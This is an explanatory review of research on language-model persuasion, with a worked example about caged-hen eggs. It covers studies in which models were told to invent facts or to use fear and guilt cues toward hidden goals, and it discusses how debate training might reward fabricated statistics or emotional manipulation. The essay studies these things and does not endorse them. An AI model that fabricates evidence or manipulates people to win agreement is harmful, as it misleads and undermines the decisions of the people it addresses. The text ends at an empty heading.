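# Emotional and Deceptive Strategies in Language-Model Persuasion: The Evidence and What It Predicts for AI Debate on Moral Questions

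## Persuasion, its strategies and how experiments measure them

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can persuade people. In experiments, people who discuss politics with a model for a few minutes often move closer to the position that researchers told the model to defend. Many people suspect that models do this by stirring emotion or deceiving.

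The suspicion also bears on AI safety. Some researchers propose training models by having them argue against each other before a judge, and such training rewards whatever wins. On a moral question, the judge has no known correct answer to check the arguments against, so it matters which kinds of argument persuade people.

### Four strategies

Take the claim that it is wrong to buy eggs from caged hens. A speaker could argue for it in any of these ways.

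| Strategy | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Tries to change a judgement by arousing a feeling | "Picture a hen who has never once stretched her wings. Your breakfast paid for that cage." |
| Logical | Gives premises and draws a conclusion from them | "It is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit. Cages cause great suffering, and all you gain is a cheaper egg. So buying the egg is wrong." |
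| Information-based | Relies on many facts and pieces of evidence | "A conventional battery cage gives each hen about 550 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper. She cannot dust-bathe in it. The European Union banned these cages in 2012." |
| Deceptive | Tries to create a false belief | "In a survey of 4,000 vets, 97 per cent called caged eggs the cruellest food on sale." (No such survey exists.) |

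The categories overlap because deception concerns whether the speaker is honest, while the other three labels describe what the message contains. A deceptive message can therefore also be emotional, logical or full of figures. The description of the hen appeals to pity and guilt but may be entirely true. The invented survey is a false statistic, and a listener who cannot check it will take it for information. A logical argument can rest on a false premise, and an information-based message can be inaccurate. Researchers often measure information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in one conversation, which counts false claims the same as true ones.

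Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which skips that process by deceiving them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulation more broadly, as exploiting mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Under this definition, deception is one kind of manipulation, and playing on someone's feelings can also be manipulative, even if it creates no false belief.

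They also concede that the distinction is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. Appeals to emotion can also be legitimate, since feelings can carry information that belongs in good deliberation.

This is especially awkward for moral questions, as appeals to guilt show. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle lists guilt trips among the common manipulative tactics, but adds that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if the act really is seriously immoral. Whether the line about breakfast is fair or manipulative therefore depends on whether buying the egg is wrong, which is the point in dispute. Noggle also observes that a speaker can manipulate people by choosing which accurate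 information to give them. For example, a speaker could state true facts about cages and leave out injury and disease in free-range flocks.

### Three questions that need different studies

People often conflate three questions about AI persuasion: which strategies appear in model-written text, which change people's opinions, and which become more common when developers train models to persuade.

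To study what models write, researchers collect model output and have people or another model label each message for features such as appeals to fear or checkable claims. They then count how often each feature appears. These counts don't measure whether the features make a message more persuasive.

For evidence on what changes minds, researchers need to assign the strategies themselves, at random. Some participants talk to a model with instructions to tell stories, others to a model with instructions to cite evidence. Because chance alone decided who met which, a clear difference in opinion afterwards is an effect of the instructions. (It may not be an effect of the evidence as such. A model with orders to cite evidence might also write longer replies.)

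Measuring the effect of training requires comparing the model's behaviour before and after. Researchers can use reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. Another method, which takes less computation, uses a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far each candidate reply will move the listener, and keeps only the reply with the best score. A strategy that works well on people will not necessarily spread under either method, because if the original model almost never produces it, there is little to reward or select. A useless habit can spread because it tends to accompany a useful one.

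*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) combined all three kinds of study in experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, assigned one of eight strategy prompts at random, and used a reward model to choose among candidate replies. In this study, the largest on the subject, information-dense conversation was the most persuasive.

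*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that what a model writes can be a poor guide to what persuades people. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. In both versions of the experiment, the model had a hidden goal of moving the participant towards one side. In one version, the researchers explicitly instructed it to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they left out this instruction and prohibited deception and invented facts.

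In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies contained at least one manipulative cue when the model had explicit instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% without them. But there was no significant difference in how often people changed their minds about policy. On a mock investment task, however, the manipulative instructions more often strengthened a view that people already leaned towards, and on a choice between health supplements they more often reversed people's preferences.

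Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues correlated with opinion change. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change, while maligning other groups and sowing doubt about the listener's surroundings correlated with more. The team did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons it made. A model may well produce more guilt appeals when a listener is already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain the guilt appeals. Only an experiment that randomly assigned guilt appeals could settle whether they reduce persuasion.

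### Measuring a persuasive effect

In the usual experiment, participants rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, talk to a model or read its message, and then rate the claim again. A control group also rates the claim twice, but nobody tries to persuade them in between. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points, where one point is one step on the scale.

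Suppose 200 people rate the claim about caged eggs, and researchers randomly assign half of them to a conversation with a model. Both groups start at an average of 50. Afterwards the conversation group averages 61 and the control group 53. The control group moved 3 points without anyone arguing with them, perhaps because people reconsidered when asked a second time. The persuasive effect is therefore 61 − 53 = 8 percentage points, not the 11 that a study without a control group would have reported.

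Some studies use five-point or seven-point scales, so comparing results across studies requires a common unit. Cohen's d divides the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If the averages differ by 8 points and the standard deviation is 20 in both groups, d = 8 / 20 = 0.4. With a standard deviation of 40, the same difference would give 0.2. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a slight downward correction for small samples, which lowers 0.4 to about 0.398 in this example.

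Simon compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

The measured effect of a persuasive conversation depends on what the control group received. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a persuasive conversation with no persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group a set of cards that favoured one side, so their figures measure what the model added beyond the effect of the cards. A weak result in that design can mean that the model was unpersuasive or that the cards were unusually persuasive, and the cards were unusually persuasive in the health experiments, where the model did worst.

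Ratings also measure only stated opinion. When Akbulut and colleagues asked people to act on the policy questions, those who had talked to the model were more willing to sign a petition than those who had read the cards, but the two groups did not differ reliably in their willingness to donate money.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 effect sizes from 7 studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (g = 0.02, 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093). About three quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, all well behind those of late 2026. The human texts were typically more vivid and emotional than the model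 texts, which were more analytical.

### Debate as a training method

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for a person to judge unaided. The basic game has five steps:

1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
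4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. Each model's reward depends on winning, and one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss.

The last step makes the game zero-sum. If the winner scores +1 and the loser −1, neither model gains by going easy on the other. Reinforcement learning then makes the winning behaviour more frequent over many games. The judge can be a person or, since human time is expensive, a model trained to predict human verdicts. To measure how much the opponent contributes, researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge unopposed.

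The reward does not include any measure of truth. Winning is tied to being right through a premise that Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The reasoning is that a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. For example, a debater who cites the imaginary survey of vets will struggle to answer when the opponent asks who carried it out. If the premise holds, honest debaters win more often and training makes honesty more common. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

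Researchers can test whether debate favors the honest debater when the questions have known answers. Irving and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits, each with a correct label. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them, the honest one won for 88.9% of the images.

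No one can supply such a label for the claim about caged eggs. Without it, we can't calculate how often the judge is right or tell whether a debater won by making the better case or by performing better. Irving and colleagues granted that a reader could accept debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions, and they asked whether argument could move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. Judges might just keep their existing beliefs. They might also keep accepting a debater's emotionally convincing point after the opponent had shown that another of that debater's points was misleading, although under the intended rules one exposed flaw should be enough to lose.

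Another gap is that the premise covers only lies. The picture of the hen in her cage may contain no false statement for an opponent to expose, so training could favour such appeals even if every outright lie lost the debate.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of the premise without needing to know the correct answers. It counts a model as lying when the model argues against the position it consistently took before the debate. This definition makes lying measurable on moral questions, but a debater can be sincere and mistaken, so an advantage for sincere debaters would not show that the judge had reached the right moral answer.

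## Anthropic's 2024 test of four ways to write an argument

The belief that deception is a language model's best persuasive strategy rests largely on one early experiment. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published in April 2024, Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic compared arguments that models wrote under four prompts. The prompt that allowed a model to make things up produced the most persuasive arguments. They tested five Anthropic models, from Claude Instant 1.2 to Claude 3 Opus. All five are now several generations old, so the result is more useful as history than as a measure of what current models can do.

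### How the experiment worked

The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected people to hold fairly weak opinions, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. They avoided polarised subjects because entrenched opinions might hardly change, whatever the argument. Each topic had a supporting and an opposing claim, for a total of 56. One claim was that emotional AI companions should be regulated.

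The models wrote arguments of about 250 words for these claims, under four prompts:

- **Compelling case:** write an argument that would convince someone who is undecided, sceptical or even opposed.
- **Role-playing expert:** write as an expert persuader, mixing pathos, logos and ethos (the classical names for appeals to emotion, to reason and to the speaker's credibility).
- **Logical reasoning:** justify the position with convincing logical reasoning.
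- **Deceptive:** make the argument as convincing as possible, with freedom to invent facts, statistics and "credible" sources.

For comparison, three people wrote an argument for each claim, with a bonus on offer for the most persuasive writer.

The study had 3,832 participants. Each reader rated a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read one argument in its favour and rated the claim again. An argument's score was the average change among its three readers. If one reader moved from 3 to 4, another stayed at 5 and the third moved from 2 to 4, the score was (1 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1.

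As a control, some people read arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as that water freezes at 0°C. Their opinions hardly changed, which suggests that readers were not answering at random or agreeing with whatever they read. But this control doesn't measure how much ratings on an unsettled question would drift if researchers asked twice without showing an argument, so the raw scores may overstate the persuasive effect. Comparisons between the four prompts are more reliable, because drift should affect them all equally.

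Averaged over the four prompts, Claude 3 Opus was about as persuasive as the human writers, with no statistically significant difference. Durmus and colleagues concluded that rhetorical and emotional language worked less well than logical reasoning and evidence, even when the evidence was inaccurate. The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall, though the prompts worked differently on different models. The researchers published the scores for each prompt in a chart but did not give the figures in the text. They describe significance tests comparing models with human writers, but none comparing the prompts.

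The precision of the ranking can be roughly estimated from the number of ratings. If each model wrote one argument per claim under each prompt, then 56 claims × 5 models × 3 readers gives 840 ratings per prompt. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) counts 3,939 entries in the public dataset, which fits this estimate once the human-written arguments and the control are added. If changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two prompts is 1.96 × √(1/840 + 1/840), or about 0.1 points. For any single model, with 168 ratings per prompt, it is about 0.2. Real margins would probably be wider, since several readers rated the same argument. Most readers moved by one point or not at all, so differences between prompts could easily be as small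 as these margins. The overall ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the ranking for any one model.

### What the deceptive prompt changed

The deceptive arguments may have won because they were specific and sounded well sourced. A model that doesn't have to find real evidence can fill its 250 words with percentages, named institutions and expert endorsements. The logical prompt asked for reasoning, but none of the four prompts asked for accurate evidence, and a truthful argument with as many figures might have done just as well. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) offers some support for this, citing work by Teigen and colleagues in which prompts for statistical arguments beat prompts for narrative ones.

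The label "deceptive" also describes what the model was allowed to do, not necessarily what it did. Durmus and colleagues report no fact-check of the arguments. Some of the deceptive arguments may be largely true, and some of the logical ones may contain errors, since models of that period often made up facts even when they hadn't been told they could.

In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined the deceptive arguments from Anthropic's dataset with new ones from Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models, and sorted the deceptive moves into eight strategies. They classed only two as falsification: manipulating information, which covers both inventing facts and selecting data misleadingly, and misusing authority, for example by fabricating an endorsement. The other six include fallacious reasoning and slanted framing. In Anthropic's original arguments, manipulated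 information, slanted framing and emotional manipulation were the strategies that most often occurred together. The deceptive prompt's success therefore can't show that deception persuades better than emotion, because the deceptive arguments also used emotion.

None of the four prompts isolated emotion. The prompt that had the model role-play an expert called for appeals to emotion, reason and credibility in a single 250-word argument. If those arguments did worse, the emotional appeals may have been unpersuasive, or they may have displaced more persuasive evidence. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to add an emotional passage to an argument without changing its evidence.

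A later reanalysis weakly supports the idea that sounding well sourced helps. In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used word lists and simple rules to score the arguments in Anthropic's dataset on 15 dimensions, such as evidence, logic and sentiment. They fitted a statistical model to predict whether a reader would move by more than one point. The distinctive signal in this dataset was authority and credibility, which covers professional titles, names of institutions, phrases such as "studies show" and an absence of hedging. Evidence had a weaker association with opinion change, but "studies show" and the names of organisations count towards both dimensions, so their effects are hard to separate. The predictions were also poor. The more detailed version of the model was right 53.3% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right about 67% of the time.

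### Separating falsity from specificity

To find out whether falsity itself persuades, an experiment would have to vary truth and specificity independently. Here is how it might look for the claim that it is wrong to buy eggs from caged hens:

| | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Battery cages leave hens very little room." | "A conventional battery cage gives each hen about 550 square centimetres." |
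| **False** | "Battery cages leave hens no room to stand." | "A conventional battery cage gives each hen about 210 square centimetres." |

Durmus and colleagues' logical and deceptive prompts come closest to comparing a vague true argument with a specific false one. Suppose the vague true argument moves readers by 0.3 points and the specific false one by 0.8. Without a result for a specific true argument, the 0.5-point gap could be due to either the added detail or the falsehood. If a specific true argument also moved readers by 0.8 points, specificity would explain the whole gap. If it moved them by only 0.3, detail alone would add nothing, and the falsehood would explain the gap.

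Matching the amount of detail would still not be enough, because a liar can also choose a more damaging number. A cage of 210 square centimetres would be much worse than one of 550, so a reader who believed the false figure and changed their view more would be responding sensibly to a stronger claim. Researchers could ask a separate group how strongly each statement would support the conclusion if it were true, then pair true and false statements of equal strength. They would also need to fact-check every argument and keep the length and the instructions to persuade the same.

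Yeo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write new arguments on ten of Anthropic's topics and tested them on 602 people. Eight groups read arguments that each used a single deceptive strategy, while a control group read arguments that relied only on facts, such as verifiable statistics and real research findings. When the argument opposed the reader's existing view, manipulated information changed opinions significantly more than the factual arguments did. In 69.7% of those trials, readers moved in the intended direction.

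Two other findings suggest that falsehood itself does not explain that result. Arguments that exploited uncertainty also beat the factual ones, and these work by shifting the burden of proof to the other side, which requires no invented facts. Yeo and colleagues report no such advantage for arguments that misused authority, although these also rely on falsification. If falsehood itself made arguments more persuasive, invented endorsements should have done better.

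The experiment can't settle the matter, since Yeo and colleagues don't report matching the factual and manipulated arguments on the number or strength of their claims. Each strategy also had only 20 texts, one for each side of the ten topics, so a few unusually good or bad texts could have affected the results. Later experiments addressed the problem more directly by instructing a model to fabricate or restricting it to true claims.

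Debate training could teach a model to lie even if being false doesn't itself make a claim more persuasive. A model that gains from being specific may learn to invent statistics, because on an obscure question there may be no striking true one to cite, and making one up is then the easiest way to be specific. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that the prompting and training methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

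### A single message that nobody answered

Readers in Durmus and colleagues' study saw one argument at a time, with no opponent to challenge any invented claims. The deceptive prompt's success therefore doesn't contradict Irving and colleagues' premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The choice of topics probably also made the invented facts more persuasive. People with weakly held opinions on the rules for space exploration are unlikely to know the relevant figures. In Yeo and colleagues' experiment, readers who said they knew more about a topic changed their views less when manipulated information opposed them.

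Exposing a false figure may not undo its effect. Yeo and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud while they read deceptive arguments. One thought a statistic was absurdly high but still found the argument plausible without the numbers. Another didn't know whether the figures for electric cars were real, yet moved from strongly opposing a ban on petrol cars to being neutral. A debate judge who reasoned this way might reject the number and keep the conclusion. But these are only a few individual reactions, and an opponent who showed that a figure was invented might weaken the argument more than a reader's private doubt would.

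### Can a model stand in for the human reader?

Durmus and colleagues also tried to automate the experiment by having models rate how persuasive the arguments were. The models' scores correlated poorly with how much people's opinions changed. The researchers suggested that models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

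Noise in the human scores may be another reason. Each argument had only three readers, so its average score can be far from its true effect. If, for example, true effects vary between arguments with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and readers of the same argument vary with a standard deviation of 1, then real differences between arguments account for 0.09 / (0.09 + 1/3), or about 21%, of the variance in the three-reader averages. Even a judge who knew every true effect would then have an expected correlation of only about √0.21 ≈ 0.46 with the human scores.

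But noise can't explain everything. Gong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict which readers in Anthropic's dataset would change their minds. It predicted a change almost every time, which made it little use for telling good arguments from bad ones. It caught 98.4% of the real shifts, but only 32.6% of its positive predictions were correct.

GPT-4o did far better on a different task, which was to choose between two arguments. In 85.5% of pairs, it picked the argument that crowd workers had called more convincing. The dataset dates from 2016, so GPT-4o may have seen it in training. Recognising what people call convincing seems easier than predicting what will change their minds.

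Labruna and colleagues found a similar weakness on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. Five models, including OpenAI's o3, judged pairs of replies in which only one had earned that credit. When the models scored each reply separately, they gave the successful one the higher score in about 54% to 57% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When they saw both replies together, they tended to choose whichever came second. Asking a model to reason about specific persuasion strategies before scoring improved its predictions.

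These judges are all well behind the models of late 2026, which may do better. But the weakness matters for any debate training that uses a model as the judge. If that model's verdicts don't follow human opinion, the debaters will learn tactics that persuade the model but may not persuade people.

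## The British study of eight persuasion strategies in conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, released the results in July 2025 and published them in *Science* that December. Their participants held live text conversations with a model, unlike the readers in Anthropic's 2024 test. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

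### How the conversations worked

Each conversation was about one of 707 political issues, which covered subjects such as healthcare, immigration and housing and were balanced between left-leaning and right-leaning positions. Participants rated their agreement on three 0-to-100 scales and explained their view in writing. The model then argued for a position fixed in advance. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

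The total of 76,977 participants represents 42,357 different people, because those who took part in more than one of the three experiments were counted each time. The 19 models ranged from a version of Alibaba's Qwen small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the strongest available in spring 2025.

Talking to a model persuaded people more than reading its text. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people 2.9 points more than the message did. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

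### The eight strategies

The basic prompt contained only an instruction for the model to be as persuasive as possible. The other seven described particular persuasion strategies, most of them from research on political campaigns.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Effect compared with the basic prompt (pp) | Checkable claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
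| Combined | Choose freely among all the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques found in UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative | −0.02 | 6.9 |
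| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's core moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views at length before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Each effect is an average over all three experiments, with a margin of error of about 0.45 points. The claim counts come from the third experiment, which used only GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

Compared with the control group, the information prompt moved people by 10.60 points and the basic prompt by 8.34, so asking for facts made the models about 27% more persuasive. The combined and debate prompts came next, with effects too close to separate. Moral reframing and deep canvassing were reliably less persuasive than the basic prompt, but even deep canvassing moved people by roughly 6.8 points (8.34 − 1.53).

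The information prompt didn't rank first in every set of conversations. In the earliest set, which covered only ten issues and used mostly small open models, the debate prompt added 1.97 points and the information prompt added 1.41, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

None of the eight strategies is defined by arousing emotion, so the study provides limited evidence about emotional appeals. Storytelling, the closest of the eight, had a slightly positive effect compared with the basic prompt in one large set of conversations (+0.75) and a slightly negative effect in another (−0.80), neither statistically significant. A story can also be told without much emotion, and the basic prompt did not restrict the models' use of emotion.

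The researchers had GPT-4o grade a random sample of 1,000 conversations, and it found that models mostly used the strategy they had been given. The poor results for the psychological strategies therefore don't seem to come from models ignoring their instructions. The strategies may instead suit chatbots badly. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may see AI as less empathetic than a human, and they stress that their results don't show these strategies to be weaker in general. A model also has no personal experiences to share, and in deep canvassing it spends its opening turns asking questions, which leaves fewer turns for arguments.

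Moral reframing depends on knowing what the listener values. The researchers separately tested whether giving the model information about the participant made it more persuasive. This information included their initial rating and reasons for it and, in some conditions, their age, ideology and party. Providing it added only 0.43 points on average, so tailoring an argument to the listener apparently did little for these models, at least with the information they had.

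### What the claim counts can and can't explain

The researchers measured information density by having GPT-4o count the checkable claims in every conversation. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated strongly with the model's (r = 0.87).

Prompts that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of opinion change (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts its interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

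This slope does not prove that adding a claim to a conversation adds 0.30 points, because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims. Asking a model for facts can also change how long its replies are, how confident it sounds, or how much it asks about the listener.

In the third experiment, the norms prompt led to 12.0 claims per conversation, compared with 4.3 under the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been about 2.3 points more persuasive than the basic prompt, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. The debate prompt led to nearly the same number of claims as the norms prompt and was 2.1 points more persuasive. Presumably other people's agreement with a policy is a weaker reason to support it than evidence of what the policy would do.

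The return on each claim also seems to shrink as claims pile up:

- In the GPT-4o conversations from the first experiment, the information prompt added 6.4 claims and 2.65 points compared with the basic prompt, or about 0.41 points per claim.
- In the third experiment it added 17.5 claims and 2.81 points, or about 0.16 points per claim.

The second group of listeners heard nearly three times as many additional claims as the first, but the additional persuasion was almost the same. Diminishing returns could explain this, as could differences between the models used in these experiments.

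To check the claim counts, the researchers also used participants' ratings of how much they had learned from the conversation. These ratings predicted persuasion at least as well as the claim counts did, so the result is less likely to be an artifact of how GPT-4o counts claims. However, people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say they learned something.

These were mostly policy questions, on which there is plenty of evidence to cite. The information prompt might be less persuasive on a moral question where both sides agree about the facts. Another figure about cage size is unlikely to change the mind of someone who already accepts the facts about battery cages and still thinks buying the eggs is fine.

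### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers again compared the ratings with those of the two fact-checkers and found a correlation of 0.84. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims across all conversations did.

The information prompt made this worse for every model in the third experiment. Each cell below gives the average under the other seven prompts, then the figure under the information prompt.

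| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more true claims to each listener, as well as more false ones. Multiplying the averages gives about 17 accurate claims instead of 7, and about 10.5 inaccurate ones instead of 2. Because both numbers rose, we can't tell from this comparison which kind of claim persuaded people.

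Grok-3's results hint that false claims have no special power to persuade. Under the information prompt, it made about 16 accurate claims per conversation, nearly the same as GPT-4.5. It also made about 19 inaccurate ones, compared with 6 for GPT-4.5, yet it was 3.7 points less persuasive. This is weak evidence, though, because it compares only two models, and they differ in many other ways.

The researchers also estimated what happens when someone combines the most effective model, prompt and training. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations that it predicted would be the most persuasive, and then looked at how those conversations had actually gone. They moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' July 2025 preprint, they contained 22.1 claims each, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average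 conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That works out as follows:

- **Most persuasive conversations:** 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6 inaccurate claims and 15.5 accurate ones
- **Average conversation:** 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9 inaccurate claims and 4.7 accurate ones

The most persuasive conversations therefore had about seven times as many inaccurate claims, although the inaccurate share had not even doubled. Most of the increase came from the sheer number of claims. (The final version of the paper gives 22.5 claims and 30.0%, which makes 6.8 inaccurate claims.)

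Inaccurate claims in this study are not necessarily lies. The information prompt asked for high-quality facts, and the errors may have appeared because the models kept making claims after running out of facts they could state reliably.

### Telling a model to make things up

Inaccurate claims and persuasiveness increased together. The inaccuracy itself may have made the models more persuasive. Alternatively, the models may have persuaded people through the volume of information they provided, and made more mistakes because they provided so much.

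Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information, and compared its conversations with those it had under the ordinary information prompt. The share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by a statistically significant 2.51 percentage points. Its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, which was not significant (p = 0.157).

The researchers took this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product. Their conditions were more closely matched than those in Anthropic's 2024 test, because both versions of the model had instructions to be informative.

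But the instruction to fabricate barely changed what the model did. It raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points. Models in this experiment made about 9.1 claims per conversation under the information prompt, so the increase amounts to 9.1 × 0.0251 ≈ 0.23 more false claims per conversation, or roughly one more in every four or five conversations. The researchers were trying to detect the effect of this small increase.

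If replacing a true claim with a false one made a conversation a full point more persuasive, a very large effect, the fabrication instruction would have added only about 0.23 points. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1.7 to +0.3 points, so the experiment could not have ruled this out. It does show that this instruction was not a useful way to make this model more persuasive, but it provides little evidence about how persuasive more thorough lying would be.

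It isn't clear why the instruction had so little effect. The model may have mostly ignored it, or it may have invented things that a fact-checker can't easily mark as false, such as a conversation with an unnamed nurse.

The researchers also compared all the conditions in each experiment, asking whether those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. They found no significant advantage in any of the three experiments. This comparison uses far more data than the fabrication test, but the number of inaccurate claims rises with the total, so the two are hard to separate statistically. Fine-tuning on successful conversations made open models more accurate without making them less persuasive, which also fits the by-product explanation.

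Even if the explanation is right, removing the false claims could make a model less persuasive. If false claims persuade exactly as well as true ones, a model that drops 7 false claims out of 22 would keep its full effect only if it could find 7 true claims to replace them.

### Newer models and the same prompt

A 2025 study of voters by Lin and colleagues gives some support to the view that information makes chatbots persuasive. Chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when the researchers barred them from using facts and evidence, PsyPost reported. However, such a ban might also make a model worse at conversation in general.

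Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the British study's information prompt on newer models and got a less clear-cut result. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people, in August and November 2025. The models argued about whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the information prompt.

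The figures below show how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side, compared with a group that saw no persuasive material. They count people who switched to the model's side, so they can't be compared with average movements on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Model | Experiment | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 18.5 | 19.2 |
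| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | November | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 | November | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | November | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Averaged over all the models, the information prompt had no advantage. Chen and colleagues conclude that its effect depends on the model: it helped Claude and Grok, hurt GPT and gave mixed results for Gemini. The evidence that it hurt GPT is much stronger than the evidence that it helped Claude and Grok. In August, the margin of error on the difference between two prompts was roughly 3 points. GPT-4.1's loss of 4.4 points exceeded that, but Claude and Grok each gained less than 1 point. Their gains were larger in November, but those estimates were also more uncertain.

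In the British study, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both became more persuasive with this prompt, so GPT models don't always respond badly to it. The difference must come from the newer models, the two American issues or the combination. With only two issues, the particular arguments a model makes about the minimum wage can sway the whole result. Such accidents would largely average out over the British study's 707 issues.

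To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations on ten features. Models cited more sources and numbers under the information prompt and appealed more to morals and values under the plain prompt, but conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the listener contact a state representative, had the strongest positive association with persuasion. GPT-5 made these suggestions unusually often under the plain prompt, so asking it for facts may have led it to use a more effective tactic less often.

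The researchers warn against treating these associations as causal. A model is more likely to suggest writing to a politician once the listener has started to agree, so the call to action may be a result of persuasion. Similarly, rebutting the listener may have gone with less opinion change because people who disagree strongly give a model more to rebut.

This study weakens the idea that more facts always make a model more persuasive. It doesn't show that facts are useless, because the plain prompt also allowed the model to use them. A capable model might already cite about as much evidence as helps its argument, and telling it to cite more could then only make it less persuasive.

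### Contests with expert debaters and canvassers

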